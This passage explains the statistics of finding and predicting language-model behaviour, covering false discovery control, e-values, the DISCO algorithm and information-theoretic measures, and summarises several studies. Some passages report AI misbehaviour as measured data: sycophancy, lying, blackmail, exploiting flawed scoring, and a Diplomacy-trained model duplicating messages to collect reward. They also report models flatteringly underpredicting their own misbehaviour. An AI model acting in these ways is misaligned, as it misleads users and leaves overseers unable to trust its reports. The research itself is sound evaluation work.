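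Chance can also affect the held-out answers, and researchers usually measure its role with a p-value. They start from a null hypothesis, which states that the supposed behaviour is absent. Here it could be that the model abandons at most 10% of its correct answers when a user claims expertise, which is no more than when users merely disagree. Suppose the model gives way in 8 out of 30 held-out conversations with such claims. If the true rate were 10%, a result of 8 or more would have a probability of about 0.008, and this is the p-value. In general, a valid p-value satisfies

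P(p ≤ a) ≤ a, for every a between 0 and 1, if the null hypothesis is true

If the null hypothesis is true, a researcher who rejects it whenever p is 0.05 or less will do so at most 5% of the time. The calculation of a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.008 does not mean that the hypothesis has a 0.8% chance of being true.

### Testing many hypotheses at once

A false-positive rate of 5% per test becomes a problem when a program proposes dozens of hypotheses. Suppose it proposes 100, of which 10 are real, and the tests detect 8 of the real ones. On average, 4.5 of the other 90 will also pass at a threshold of 0.05. The researcher would report about 12.5 regularities, more than a third of them false.

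Statisticians call this share the false discovery proportion, and its expected value the false discovery rate. If R is the number of regularities reported and V the number of those that are not real, then

FDP = V / max(R, 1)

FDR = E[FDP]

(The maximum avoids division by zero when the list is empty.) The usual way to keep this rate below a chosen target α is a procedure that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995. For m hypotheses, it has three steps:

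1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, so that p(k) is the k-th smallest.
2. Find the largest k for which p(k) ≤ kα/m.
3. Report the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values.

The limit in the second step is set to keep the share of false hypotheses among those that pass within α. With a threshold of t, at most about m × t false hypotheses will pass. If k hypotheses pass altogether, the false share is at most about mt/k, which stays within α as long as t ≤ kα/m. For example, with ten hypotheses and a target of 10%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and so on. If the four smallest p-values are 0.002, 0.015, 0.028 and 0.045, and the rest exceed 0.2, three hypotheses pass, compared with four under a fixed threshold of 0.05.

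Automated searches complicate this procedure in two ways. First, hypotheses about one model often overlap, as "it writes shorter answers" and "it gives fewer examples" do, so their p-values can be dependent, and the standard guarantee does not cover every form of dependence. Second, a search program works in batches and decides after each one whether to continue. If it kept testing a false hypothesis until p fell below 0.05, it would reach that threshold far more than 5% of the time.

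### E-values

Madras and colleagues therefore use e-values, a more recent measure of evidence. An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against that hypothesis. It is like the money held by someone who started with one dollar and bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the bettor can't expect to profit.

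The following formula, called a calibrator, converts a p-value into an e-value. The researcher must choose κ, a number between 0 and 1, before seeing the data:

E = κ × p^(κ − 1)

With κ = 0.5, this becomes E = 0.5 × p^(−0.5). A batch of answers with p = 0.01 gives an e-value of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. A batch with p = 0.25 gives 1, which leaves the stake unchanged, and one with p = 1 gives 0.5, which halves it.

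The bettor can put all her winnings from one batch into the next, so e-values from successive batches multiply. Two batches with p = 0.01, each converted to an e-value of 5, give a product of 25. If the null hypothesis is true, the running product has at most a 1 in 25 chance of ever reaching 25, however long the researcher continues. P-values can't be multiplied in this way, because under a true null hypothesis the product of two p-values can be 0.0001 or below about once in 1,000 attempts, ten times as often as a valid p-value would be.

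The counterpart of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values is called eBH. If E[k] is the k-th largest of K e-values, eBH reports the k* hypotheses with the largest ones, where

k* = the largest k for which k × E[k] / K ≥ 1/α

With ten hypotheses and a target of 10%, k × E[k] has to be at least 100. Suppose the largest e-values are 250, 60, 40 and 5, and the others are lower still:

| k | E[k] | k × E[k] | At least 100? |
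|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 | Yes |
| 2 | 60 | 120 | Yes |
| 3 | 40 | 120 | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | No |

None of the remaining products can exceed 50, so eBH keeps three hypotheses. If the fourth e-value had been 25, like that of the hypothesis with two batches at p = 0.01, its product would have been exactly 100 and eBH would have kept four.

eBH's guarantee holds no matter how the e-values depend on one another. But the researcher has to fix K, the upper limit on the number of hypotheses, before the search. If she had allowed for 30 hypotheses and tested only ten, k × E[k] would have had to reach 300, and eBH would have kept none of the ten.

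### The DISCO algorithm

Madras and colleagues designed DISCO (Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened e-processes), an algorithm that can use the number of hypotheses actually tested. An e-process is the running product of e-values for one hypothesis.

They define a behaviour by means of a null hypothesis, for example that a model's summaries of famous novels exceed 100 words at most 20% of the time. To discover the behaviour is to reject that null hypothesis. A discovery algorithm may send a fixed number of queries to the model, its budget, and returns a list of rejected null hypotheses. DISCO spends the budget as follows:

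1. A language model, the selector, proposes a new hypothesis or chooses one that needs more evidence.
2. The first time a hypothesis comes up, another model call fixes the statistical test, its baseline and its direction.
3. A separate call, which has seen none of the earlier answers, writes a batch of queries.
4. The target model answers them, a program or a judge model labels the answers, and the test produces a p-value.
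5. The algorithm converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it into the e-process.
6. When the budget runs out, the algorithm applies eBH, with K equal to the number of hypotheses tested.

Using this number is risky because it may itself depend on luck. Imagine a selector that spends its whole budget on the first hypothesis that starts well. If a false hypothesis has a lucky start, the selector will test few others. K will then be small, and eBH will require less evidence when it ought to require more. DISCO's guarantee therefore rests on four assumptions:

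- **Freezing.** The algorithm stops testing a hypothesis when its e-process reaches a ceiling fixed in advance, or after a fixed number of batches.
- **Binning.** The selector learns only which broad range each e-process falls into, such as "weak" or "moderate" evidence. It does not see the target model's answers.
- **Known null distribution.** The researcher knows how the p-values would be distributed if the null hypothesis were true.
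- **Memoryless sampling.** Each answer depends only on its own prompt, as it does when an unchanging model starts every conversation afresh.

Under these assumptions, with eBH run at level α,

FDR ≤ α × E_A + K_max × P_H

E_A is the largest expected value of a true null hypothesis's e-process, given that it has stayed below the ceiling. P_H is the probability that such an e-process reaches the ceiling, and K_max is the largest number of hypotheses the budget allows. With κ = 0.5, a ceiling of 200, three batches per hypothesis and at most 30 hypotheses, E_A is about 1 and P_H is about 0.00006. For a target of 5%, the bound is 0.05 × 1 + 30 × 0.00006, or about 5.2%. Poorly chosen settings weaken the bound, which rises to 12% with κ = 0.2 and a ceiling of 50.

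In their experiments, Madras and colleagues used a bound that is calculated after each run and is usually tighter. It applies only to runs in which no false hypothesis reaches the ceiling. They put the average probability of such a run at about 96% for text tasks and 98% for image tasks.

### What correction costs

The experiments covered five tasks. For text, the algorithms searched for dishes whose recipes are shorter in English than in French, and for topics on which a model answers without words such as "perhaps". For images, they searched for patterns in the colour of cats, the hand people use, and how well a model completes symmetrical drawings.

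Madras and colleagues compared DISCO with five methods in which a language model reports regularities without a statistical test. They then added eBH to each method and reserved half the budget for testing. Another algorithm, BUW-eBH, works in batches like DISCO but fixes the limit on hypotheses in advance. They set the target false discovery rate at 10%.

Nobody has a complete list of these models' true behaviours, so a verifier in a fresh context tested each reported regularity on 100 new queries. The verifier was told to try to disprove the claim as well as support it, and a regularity with p ≤ 0.05 counted as a true discovery. To estimate the false discovery rate, Madras and colleagues mainly relied on the fact that p-values of false hypotheses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. About half of those p-values should therefore exceed 0.5, so doubling the share of reported regularities with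 p above 0.5 estimates the share that are false.

In the table, arrows lead from the result without eBH to the result with it. True discoveries are averages per run.

| Method | FDR, text | True discoveries, text | FDR, images | True discoveries, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model about itself | 0.93 → 0.01 | 1.0 → 0.5 | 0.67 → 0.19 | 3.6 → 2.4 |
| Fixed categories | 0.70 → 0.02 | 1.3 → 0.3 | 0.67 → 0.07 | 2.0 → 1.3 |
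| Fixed categories, repeated samples | 0.63 → 0.02 | 2.2 → 1.5 | 0.59 → 0.10 | 2.6 → 1.4 |
| Adaptive search for failures | 0.45 → 0.00 | 3.1 → 2.6 | 0.51 → 0.10 | 3.7 → 2.7 |
| Investigator with a research log | 0.27 → 0.02 | 4.0 → 3.0 | 0.53 → 0.10 | 3.5 → 2.4 |
| BUW-eBH | 0.01 | 4.4 | 0.00 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 0.00 | 7.1 | 0.01 | 6.9 |

Madras and colleagues report that the uncorrected methods had average false discovery rates of 0.4 to 0.95 across all tasks, with rates on single tasks ranging from 0.08 to 1.00. Adding eBH brought the averages down to around the target or below it, but also removed 36% of the true discoveries on average. DISCO made over 60% more true discoveries than BUW-eBH. It also made more than any of the uncorrected methods, even though one of them, the investigator, reported 7.5 regularities per text run.

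Limiting the selector's information did not seem to hurt the search. A variant of DISCO that gave the selector the exact e-values and summaries of the answers made 5.3 true discoveries per run on the text tasks, compared with 8.9 for the version with three bins. The two were about equal on images.

A simpler rule did about as well as DISCO on these tasks. It reports any hypothesis whose e-process exceeds 1/α, regardless of how many others the program has tested. It made 7.9 true discoveries on text and 5.9 on images, with an estimated false discovery rate of 0.01 for both. But it exceeded its target false discovery rate in a simulation where real behaviours were rare. If nearly all the hypotheses are false, even a low error rate per test can produce more false discoveries than true ones.

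### Testing whether a hypothesis helps an observer

Another kind of test measures whether a hypothesis helps someone tell answers apart. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used one to study how the model Qwen3-235B changed as they trained it to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and often betray one another. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

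The hypotheses came from three sources. A language model read summaries of the games and proposed 14. Another 20 came from individual sparse autoencoder features whose activity rose or fell during training. The last 29 came from groups of related features, called meta-features. One meta-feature concerned a habit of posing as Napoleon or another emperor.

To test a hypothesis, Yan and colleagues had a judge model read two excerpts of 250 tokens, one from the first five batches of training and one from the last five, and decide which came later. The judge answered once without the hypothesis and once with it. The researchers used 50 pairs of excerpts and three judge models, then pooled the answers and applied McNemar's test, which counts only the cases in which the hypothesis changed whether the judge was right. A useless hypothesis should turn wrong answers into right ones as often as the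 reverse. For example, 15 corrections and 5 new mistakes give a p-value of about 0.04.

A hypothesis counted as significant if it improved accuracy with p < 0.05. By this standard, 3 of the 14 hypotheses from summaries passed (21%), as did 9 of the 20 from individual features (45%) and 26 of the 29 from meta-features (90%). Three experts who had worked on the training environment had rated the hypotheses from summaries as the most helpful, so their ratings did not predict the test results well. However, many of those hypotheses concern strategy over a whole game, such as growing hostility to Germany, which a judge would struggle to recognise in 250 tokens.

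The 90% is not a measure of how many meta-features are real. Yan and colleagues applied the 0.05 threshold to each hypothesis separately, and pooling counts three answers about the same pair as separate evidence, which can make p-values too small. More importantly, they chose one excerpt in each pair from passages that illustrated the hypothesis. The test therefore shows whether a hypothesis helps when the behaviour is present, but not how often this is the case. (For individual features, the average gain in accuracy was nearly the same with two random excerpts, at 7 percentage points instead of 8.)

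The results were less favourable when 32 people did a similar task. Of 18 hypotheses, 10 lowered people's accuracy. The judge models had gained 34 points from the hypothesis that the model switches to foreign languages more often late in training. People given a similar hypothesis did 28 points worse than without one. Each hypothesis had only five pairs, and several of the pairs for this one contained no foreign language.

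### Errors by the judge

New prompts protect against lucky samples, but not against a judge that makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a model shows some behaviour in 8% of its answers, and the null hypothesis is that the rate is at most 10%. The judge recognises 95% of the real cases, but also sees the behaviour in 5% of the other answers. It will then report a rate of

0.08 × 0.95 + 0.92 × 0.05 = 0.122

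With 10,000 answers, a test would reject a true null hypothesis with great confidence. Comparing two groups is safer, provided the judge makes the same errors in both, because such errors only shrink the difference. But if the judge is more likely to see deference when a user mentions a degree in physics, its errors can make the groups appear to differ when they do not.

Madras and colleagues used the same model to propose hypotheses and to verify them, so an error common to both stages could have gone unnoticed. This is less of a concern on the recipe task, because a program counted the words. Yan and colleagues also used a program to check one of their findings. Their model received a small reward for each message and had begun to send duplicates. It also wrote duplicate diary entries, which were not rewarded. A keyword search confirmed both habits.

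Several judges can check one another, but they can agree and still be wrong. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the three judges in the Diplomacy study was 0.04 without a hypothesis and 0.61 with one. A false hypothesis could also have led them to agree. Yan and colleagues could rule this out because they knew which excerpt came later, whereas most tests of behaviour have no known correct answer. When all three judges agreed after reading the hypothesis, they were right 97% of the time.

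### What a passed test certifies

A passed test supports the claim that a rate is above or below some baseline for the kind of prompts used. Other kinds of prompts need separate tests. A guarantee about the false discovery rate gives even weaker support to any one claim, because it applies to the whole list of regularities that passed. A target of 10% does not give every regularity on the list a 90% chance of being real. Those with the strongest evidence may be almost certain, while those that only just passed are less so.

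The baseline also determines what a discovery means. In the recipe task, Madras and colleagues set it at 10%, because the English recipe is rarely the shorter one. Suppose the English recipe is shorter for 25% of stews. With enough queries, "English recipes for stews are shorter than French ones" would count as a discovery, but it would be wrong for three out of four individual pairs of recipes.

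Likewise, a held-out test could establish beyond reasonable doubt that the model in the invented example defers to users who say they are experts more than 10% of the time, without showing how probable its apology to the physicist was.

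## How much a regularity predicts about a single output

Suppose an observer knows that the model in the invented example abandons 60% of its correct answers when a user claims expertise, and 10% otherwise. She reads a new conversation up to the user's objection and guesses whether the model will abandon its answer. She will guess better than someone who knows only the overall rate of 30%, and we can calculate by how much.

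### Behaviours as functions

Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, supply the mathematics. They write a language model as a function M, which takes a prompt from a set X and a random draw from a set R, and returns an output in a set Y. A behaviour is a second function, B, which takes the same prompt and returns a feature from a set F:

M : X × R → Y

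B : X → F

For example, B could return the probability that an answer will contain an apology, or a yes-or-no prediction of whether the model will get stuck repeating itself. B does not receive the random draw, so at best it gives the correct probability for each prompt.

Holtzman and colleagues call a behaviour explanatory to the extent that it gives information about the output. (Whether prediction is enough for explanation is a separate question.) They measure this by mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty:

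I(M(X, R); B(X)) = H(M(X, R)) − H(M(X, R) | B(X))

Here X and R stand for a prompt and a draw picked at random. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If an outcome has probability p, its occurrence carries a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so heads from a fair coin carries 1 bit and a certain outcome carries none. Entropy is the average surprise. For an event that either happens or doesn't,

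H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1.

The formula covers the whole output, including every word choice, and few regularities are meant to predict that much. Holtzman and colleagues therefore ask researchers to specify which aspect of the output a behaviour predicts and how much of the information it accounts for. In the expertise example, the aspect is whether the model abandons its correct answer.

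### The expertise example in bits

Without the regularity, the observer's uncertainty is H(0.3), or 0.88 bits. With it, she has one probability for the 40% of conversations in which the user claims expertise and another for the rest, so her average uncertainty is

0.4 × H(0.6) + 0.6 × H(0.1) = 0.4 × 0.97 + 0.6 × 0.47 = 0.67 bits

The regularity therefore supplies 0.21 bits, about a quarter of what she was missing.

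We can also count correct guesses. An observer who knows only the overall rate should always guess that the model will keep its answer, and will be right 70% of the time. One who knows the regularity should guess that the model will give way to self-declared experts and to nobody else. She will be right in

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.78

of cases. Over 1,000 conversations that means 80 more correct guesses, with 220 still wrong. The difference between 60% and 10% is large, and a held-out test would easily confirm it, yet most of the uncertainty about a single conversation remains.

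The average also combines two kinds of conversation that differ. Knowing the regularity lowers uncertainty from 0.88 to 0.47 bits when the user does not claim expertise, but raises it to 0.97 bits when he does, because the probability that the model changes its answer goes from 0.3 to 0.6, which is closer to a coin toss. Just before the model replied to the physicist, someone who knew about its deference to experts would have been less sure of the outcome than someone who didn't. She would have been less surprised by the actual reply, though, because the regularity doubles its probability, which reduces the surprise by one bit, from 1.74 to 0.74. If the model had kept its answer, she would have been more surprised than someone who didn't know the regularity (1.32 bits rather than 0.51).

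Whether the remaining 0.67 bits of uncertainty can be reduced depends on which of the two cases described earlier applies. If all prompts of the same kind have the same probability of a given outcome, the rest is chance, and no function of the prompt could predict the outcome correctly more than 78% of the time. If each prompt always produces the same outcome, a complete description of the conditions would predict it correctly every time, and the rule about experts is only a rough first version of that description.

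Like the overall rate, the amount of information depends on the mix of prompts. If 80% of users claimed expertise, the regularity would supply only 0.13 bits and raise correct guesses from 50% to 66%. For this reason, Holtzman and colleagues define mutual information relative to a distribution of prompts. They also consider an extreme distribution in which every string is equally likely. Most of those strings are gibberish, so a rule about physicists would be useless for them.

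### When a longer rule is worth having

An observer can always improve her predictions by adding conditions to the rule. To decide when to stop, Holtzman and colleagues borrow from the theory of minimum description length, which favours the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. They look for the behaviour B that minimises

|C(B)| + α × H(M(X, R) | B(X))

The first term is the length of the rule in bits under some encoding C. The second is the uncertainty that remains when the rule is known. The weight α sets how much that uncertainty matters relative to the rule's length, and Holtzman and colleagues suggest a larger α when there are many outputs to describe.

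If the rule about experts takes 150 bits to write down and α is the number of conversations, the total for 1,000 conversations is 150 + 670 = 820 bits with the rule and 881 without it, so the rule saves 61 bits. For 100 conversations, the total is 217 bits with the rule and 88 without it. A table listing the outcomes of all 1,000 conversations would leave no uncertainty about them, but it would take about 881 bits to write down, so it would save nothing. It also wouldn't help predict the outcome of the next conversation.

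If software always picks the most probable token, the model's output depends only on the prompt. By mutual information alone, the most informative behaviour is then the model itself, since running it shows exactly what it will answer. Holtzman and colleagues call this a degenerate behaviour, because it predicts everything but brings nobody closer to understanding the model. The length term lowers its score, since a copy of the model takes billions of numbers to write down. But with a large enough α the copy would still score highest, so Holtzman's group also wants behaviours to point to regularities that researchers can use to build new hypotheses.

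### Predicting whether a model will answer correctly

The rule about experts uses one fact about the prompt. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses nineteen facts about a question to predict whether a model will answer it correctly.

Eighteen of the nineteen numbers are demands, each with a written rubric that defines levels from 0 to 5 and above and gives three example questions per level. Sixteen rubrics concern abilities or knowledge, such as logical reasoning, reasoning about other people's minds, or knowledge of natural science. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A puzzle about someone's false belief might have level 4 for reasoning about minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. The nineteenth number is the chance that a random guess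 would fail, which is 75% for a question with four options.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. On a sample of questions, the correlation between its levels and the levels five people had agreed on ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the demand.

Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the questions and estimated each model's ability for each demand:

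1. Keep the questions on which no other demand has a higher level than the one of interest.
2. Calculate the model's share of correct answers at each level.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that falls as the level rises.
4. Read off the level at which the curve passes 50%.

Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should get about half of the questions at that level right, and more at lower levels. Its average accuracy on the roughly 3,800 questions behind this estimate was 62%. Adding 500 copies of the hardest ones would lower the average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. An ability therefore depends less on the mix of questions than average accuracy does.

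Zhou and colleagues combine the eighteen abilities into a profile, which they use to explain a model's individual successes and failures. In a simplified example with four abilities, a model has the profile (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question has the demands (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict that the model will fail, and they explain the failure by its second ability, which is 2 when the question requires 4. This form of explanation closely resembles Hempel's statistical schema and has the same limitation. The prediction is firm when ability and demand are far apart, but when they are equal the probability of success is only one half.

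Zhou and colleagues recommend an assessor, a separate predictor trained for each model, over a direct comparison of profiles for the most accurate predictions. Their assessor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It takes the nineteen numbers for a question and returns the probability that the model will answer correctly. They compared it with two assessors that do not use the rubrics: a random forest that takes an embedding of the question, and a small Llama model fine-tuned to make the prediction from the question's text.

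A good assessor has to rank questions correctly and give accurate probabilities. AUC measures the ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got right received a higher score than one it got wrong. Calibration error measures the average gap between the assessor's probabilities and the model's actual accuracy. If the assessor gives many questions a probability of 70%, the model should get about 70% of them right. An assessor can do well on one measure and badly on the other. One that always returns the model's average accuracy will be well calibrated on familiar questions, but its AUC will be 0.5, no better than guessing. The rule about experts is perfectly calibrated in its invented setting and has an AUC of 0.79.

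The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. Each cell shows the AUC, then the calibration error.

| Test questions | Demand levels | Embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.839, 0.011 | 0.805, 0.032 | 0.840, 0.043 |
| From new tasks | 0.810, 0.022 | 0.740, 0.047 | 0.788, 0.075 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747, 0.037 | 0.480, 0.114 | 0.692, 0.121 |

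The demand levels rank questions no better than the fine-tuned model does on familiar tasks, but they do better on unfamiliar ones, where the assessor based on embeddings falls below chance. Even so, an AUC of 0.747 means that in about one in four comparisons between a question the model got right and one it got wrong, the assessor gives the higher probability of success to the question the model got wrong.

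The loss was greatest for models trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o fell from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to incomplete coverage in their collection of questions, which included very few hard enough for the best models. They expect wider coverage to close the gap, but this remains a hypothesis. The strongest of the 15 models date from late 2024 and early 2025, and the shortage of hard questions would be more serious for their successors.

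Zhou and colleagues published their study in *Nature* as *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026). Later work has reused and revised the scales. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), the original levels rest on a rule of thumb that relates each level to the logarithm of a human success rate. It replaces this rule with estimates based on people's results on the same questions, and uses a language model to help adjust them to the world population.

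The assessor predicts only whether an answer will be correct. A model can usually get a question wrong in many ways, and the assessor doesn't predict which wrong answer it will give. The rubrics also don't cover tendencies such as sycophancy. Zhou and colleagues encourage others to extend the rubrics to such tendencies, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring them, draws on the same collection of questions.

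### Predicting how often a model will misbehave

The most thorough test of predictions about tendencies is *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026). Blandfort and Pawar compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with predictions from several other sources to find out whether a model's description contains information about that particular model.

The study used nine evaluations. Seven cover demographic bias, misuse of tools under pressure, knowledge, sycophancy, exploiting a flawed scoring scheme, lying, and blackmail and similar acts. The other two cover aspects of how a simulated airline agent follows company policy. Each evaluation is divided into conditions. For sycophancy, a condition is an academic subject, and its rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons after a user insists on another option. The twelve entries came from six developers: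 six small or medium-sized models, and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each run with and without a reasoning mode.

Each method predicted a rate for each condition. The main score is the correlation r between predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if they rise and fall together in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship. A method that predicts the same rate for every condition scores 0. Blandfort and Pawar chose each method's settings on one set of conditions and calculated the final scores on another.

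Even a perfect method would not reach 1, because the measured rates contain noise. The sycophancy evaluation has only 20 questions per subject. If the true rate is 30%, the measured one will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. Blandfort and Pawar therefore simulated pairs of repeated measurements for each model and evaluation. The correlation between the two members of a pair is the reliability of the measurement, and the highest correlation a perfect method could expect, the noise ceiling, is

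c = √reliability

They dropped every case in which reliability was below 0.5 or the model's behaviour never varied. Otherwise, a low score could have meant that there was nothing to predict.

The table shows the average correlation over all the evaluations and the result for sycophancy. (The two methods that use a model's record cover eight of the nine evaluations.)

| Source of the prediction | Average r | r for sycophancy |
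|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| The model, shown its own record on other conditions | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| An outside analyst, shown the same record | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions and asked about itself | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| The model, shown the same questions and asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.43 |
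| Other models, shown the same questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Asking a model directly about its own behaviour was almost useless. For example, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give way to pushback in any subject. More information helped, but it helped other predictors at least as much. Claude Sonnet 4, the outside analyst, made better use of a model's record than the model itself did, and asking about AI agents in general produced predictions at least as good as asking about the model. Asking about the model also biased the predictions. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, predicted rates were on average 15 percentage points lower for the model itself than for a generic agent.

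Larger models were not clearly better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, their self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible.

The best predictor does not involve the model at all. It takes the rates that other models showed under the same conditions and averages them. It has an obvious advantage, because someone has actually run those models on the test questions, and Blandfort and Pawar do not treat it as a score that self-reports ought to beat. They use it to estimate how much of a model's behaviour is its own. If r_pool is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the others, the model-specific share of the reliable variation is

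1 − (r_pool / c)²

If r_pool were 0.6 and c were 0.9, for example, the share would be 0.56. The estimates ranged from about 0.04 for knowledge, where models score lowest on largely the same subjects, to about 0.97 for the airline agent's compliance with policy. These estimates depend on which other models are compared.

Much of the variation between subjects in how often a model gives way is common to language models in general, so a researcher who finds it in one model may mistake it for a peculiarity of that model. For the airline agent, however, the average of other models had a correlation of −0.09 with the rate of policy violations, so predicting those violations requires studying the individual model.

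### From a rate to an answer

All the correlations in *Strangers to Themselves* are about rates, so even a perfect correlation might not help someone guess individual answers. A correlation of 0.53 does not mean someone could guess 53% of them.

Suppose an evaluation has equal numbers of questions in two subjects, and the model abandons 20% of its correct answers in one and 40% in the other. A method that predicts both rates exactly has a correlation of 1 between predicted and actual rates. But in both subjects, the best guess about any single answer is that the model will keep it. This guess is right 70% of the time on average, with or without the method. The method reduces uncertainty about whether the model will keep an answer from 0.88 bits to 0.85.

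A method that predicts rates poorly may still predict individual answers. This is one reason *Strangers to Themselves* does not simply contradict earlier claims that models have special knowledge of themselves. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own responses. They took the results as evidence of privileged access, meaning a model can draw on information about itself that an outside observer lacks. Each prediction was about a single prompt, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates over many prompts.

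Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' measured behaviour. Training on single prompts improved predictions about single prompts but not about rates, and the reverse held for training on rates. They suggest that a model may compute the relevant property of its answer while it processes the prompt, so that training can connect this property to a report. No single computation of this kind contains a rate over many prompts. This would explain the pattern, but they have not tested it directly.

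Blandfort and Pawar also question the earlier evidence for privileged access. Access is privileged only if outsiders cannot predict the model's behaviour equally well, and *Looking Inward* used a second model, trained on the first model's behaviour, as the outsider. They consider the average behaviour of other models a stronger comparison, because a model trained on a limited number of examples may not have learned enough to predict well.

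In their own fine-tuning, training a model to describe its behaviour also changed that behaviour, so the model partly described what it used to do.

### Forecasts without a stated rule

People can read a stated regularity such as "the model defers to experts", dispute it and apply it to a new case. Prediction alone doesn't require such a statement, since several groups have trained programs to forecast a model's behaviour on individual prompts without stating any general rule.

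In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) ran four reasoning models ten times on each prompt in six evaluations, including one for sycophancy. Depending on the model and the evaluation, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced the behaviour being tested in some runs but not in others. The outcomes on those prompts cannot all be predicted from the prompt alone.

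Kortukov and colleagues also stopped the models after each sentence of their reasoning and let them continue ten times from that point. In one example, the model was deciding whether to comply with a request. It complied in 70% of runs after a first sentence beginning "Okay, so I need to", and in 40% after one beginning "Alright, so I need to". An observer who had seen only the prompt could not have known which opening the model would produce.

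They then trained linear probes, simple formulas that turn the model's internal numbers into a prediction. After each sentence, a probe estimated the probability that the final answer would show the behaviour. The probes identified the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy. Their probability estimates were typically off by 20 to 30 percentage points in the multiple-choice evaluations and by 10 to 20 in the free-form ones. If the model has a 60% chance of complying, a probe that correctly identifies compliance as the more likely outcome will still mispredict about 40% of the answers.

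*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) describes forecasters that read the prompt, reasoning and answer from one complete run of a model and predict what would happen if someone ran the model again. One predicts rerun consistency, the probability that another run on the same prompt would give the same answer. Another predicts how much less likely the answer would become if someone removed a given part of the prompt.

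To train the forecasters, Levy and colleagues ran the target model ten times on each prompt and, for the second task, ten times on each shortened version as well. Each forecaster started as a copy of the target model and learned to output the share of matching answers directly. Once trained, it needs only one pass over the text of a single run.

The main target was OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model, tested on mathematical word problems, factual claims and logic puzzles. The forecasters predicted its behaviour more accurately than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did from the same text, using an estimated less than one ten-thousandth of the computation. The forecasters did worse without the reasoning text, and also when their training started from random parameters instead of the target model's. The reasoning therefore contains information about what the model would do next time, though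 the two larger models could not extract as much of it by reading.

A forecaster of this kind would estimate how likely the model was to apologise to the physicist, which a single run can't show. If the predicted consistency were 0.95, the apology was almost inevitable on that prompt, and if it were 0.55, chance played a large part. But the forecaster would return only this number, with no mention of experts. To learn about a different prompt, an observer would have to run the model on it and apply the forecaster again. Levy and colleagues also tested their forecaster on problems with short answers that a program can compare, and it is harder to decide whether two long apologies amount to the same answer.

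In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) trained predictors that take the internal numbers a model computes while reading a prompt and forecast the average of those it will compute while writing the answer. The predictors make this forecast before the model produces the first token of its answer. Some also forecast how much the average would vary if the model answered the same prompt repeatedly.

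Two predictors were trained to estimate how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary, using 500,000 prompts from real conversations and four answers to each from Qwen3.5-9B. On new prompts from the same collection, the better predictor ranked the prompts by this variation with a correlation of 0.83. On two other collections, the correlations for both predictors were between 0.61 and 0.68. Both overestimated the amount of variation, by between 30% and 96%.

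Such a forecast is a long list of numbers. To learn about behaviour from it, He and Jiralerspong trained probes to recognise behaviours such as deception from the internal numbers of real answers, then applied the probes to the forecasts. For all four groups of behaviours they examined, one of their predictors did better than a probe that used only the prompt's internal numbers, although some of the gains were small. A language model labelled these behaviours, and He and Jiralerspong had not checked its labels extensively against human judgements.

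They also found that when an older model, Qwen2.5, read the prompts, its internal numbers predicted the averages for Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4 almost as well as those models' own numbers did. As with the rates in *Strangers to Themselves*, much of what can be predicted about one model's output seems to be predictable from another model.

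## From an average effect to the cause of one answer

An observer can predict an answer well without knowing what caused it. In the invented example, the model abandons 60% of its correct answers when the user claims expertise and 10% when he does not, so the claim helps predict whether the model will abandon its answer. Saying that the model apologised to the physicist because he claimed expertise also implies that, without the claim, it would have kept its answer, or at least been more likely to. That can be false even if both rates are correct.

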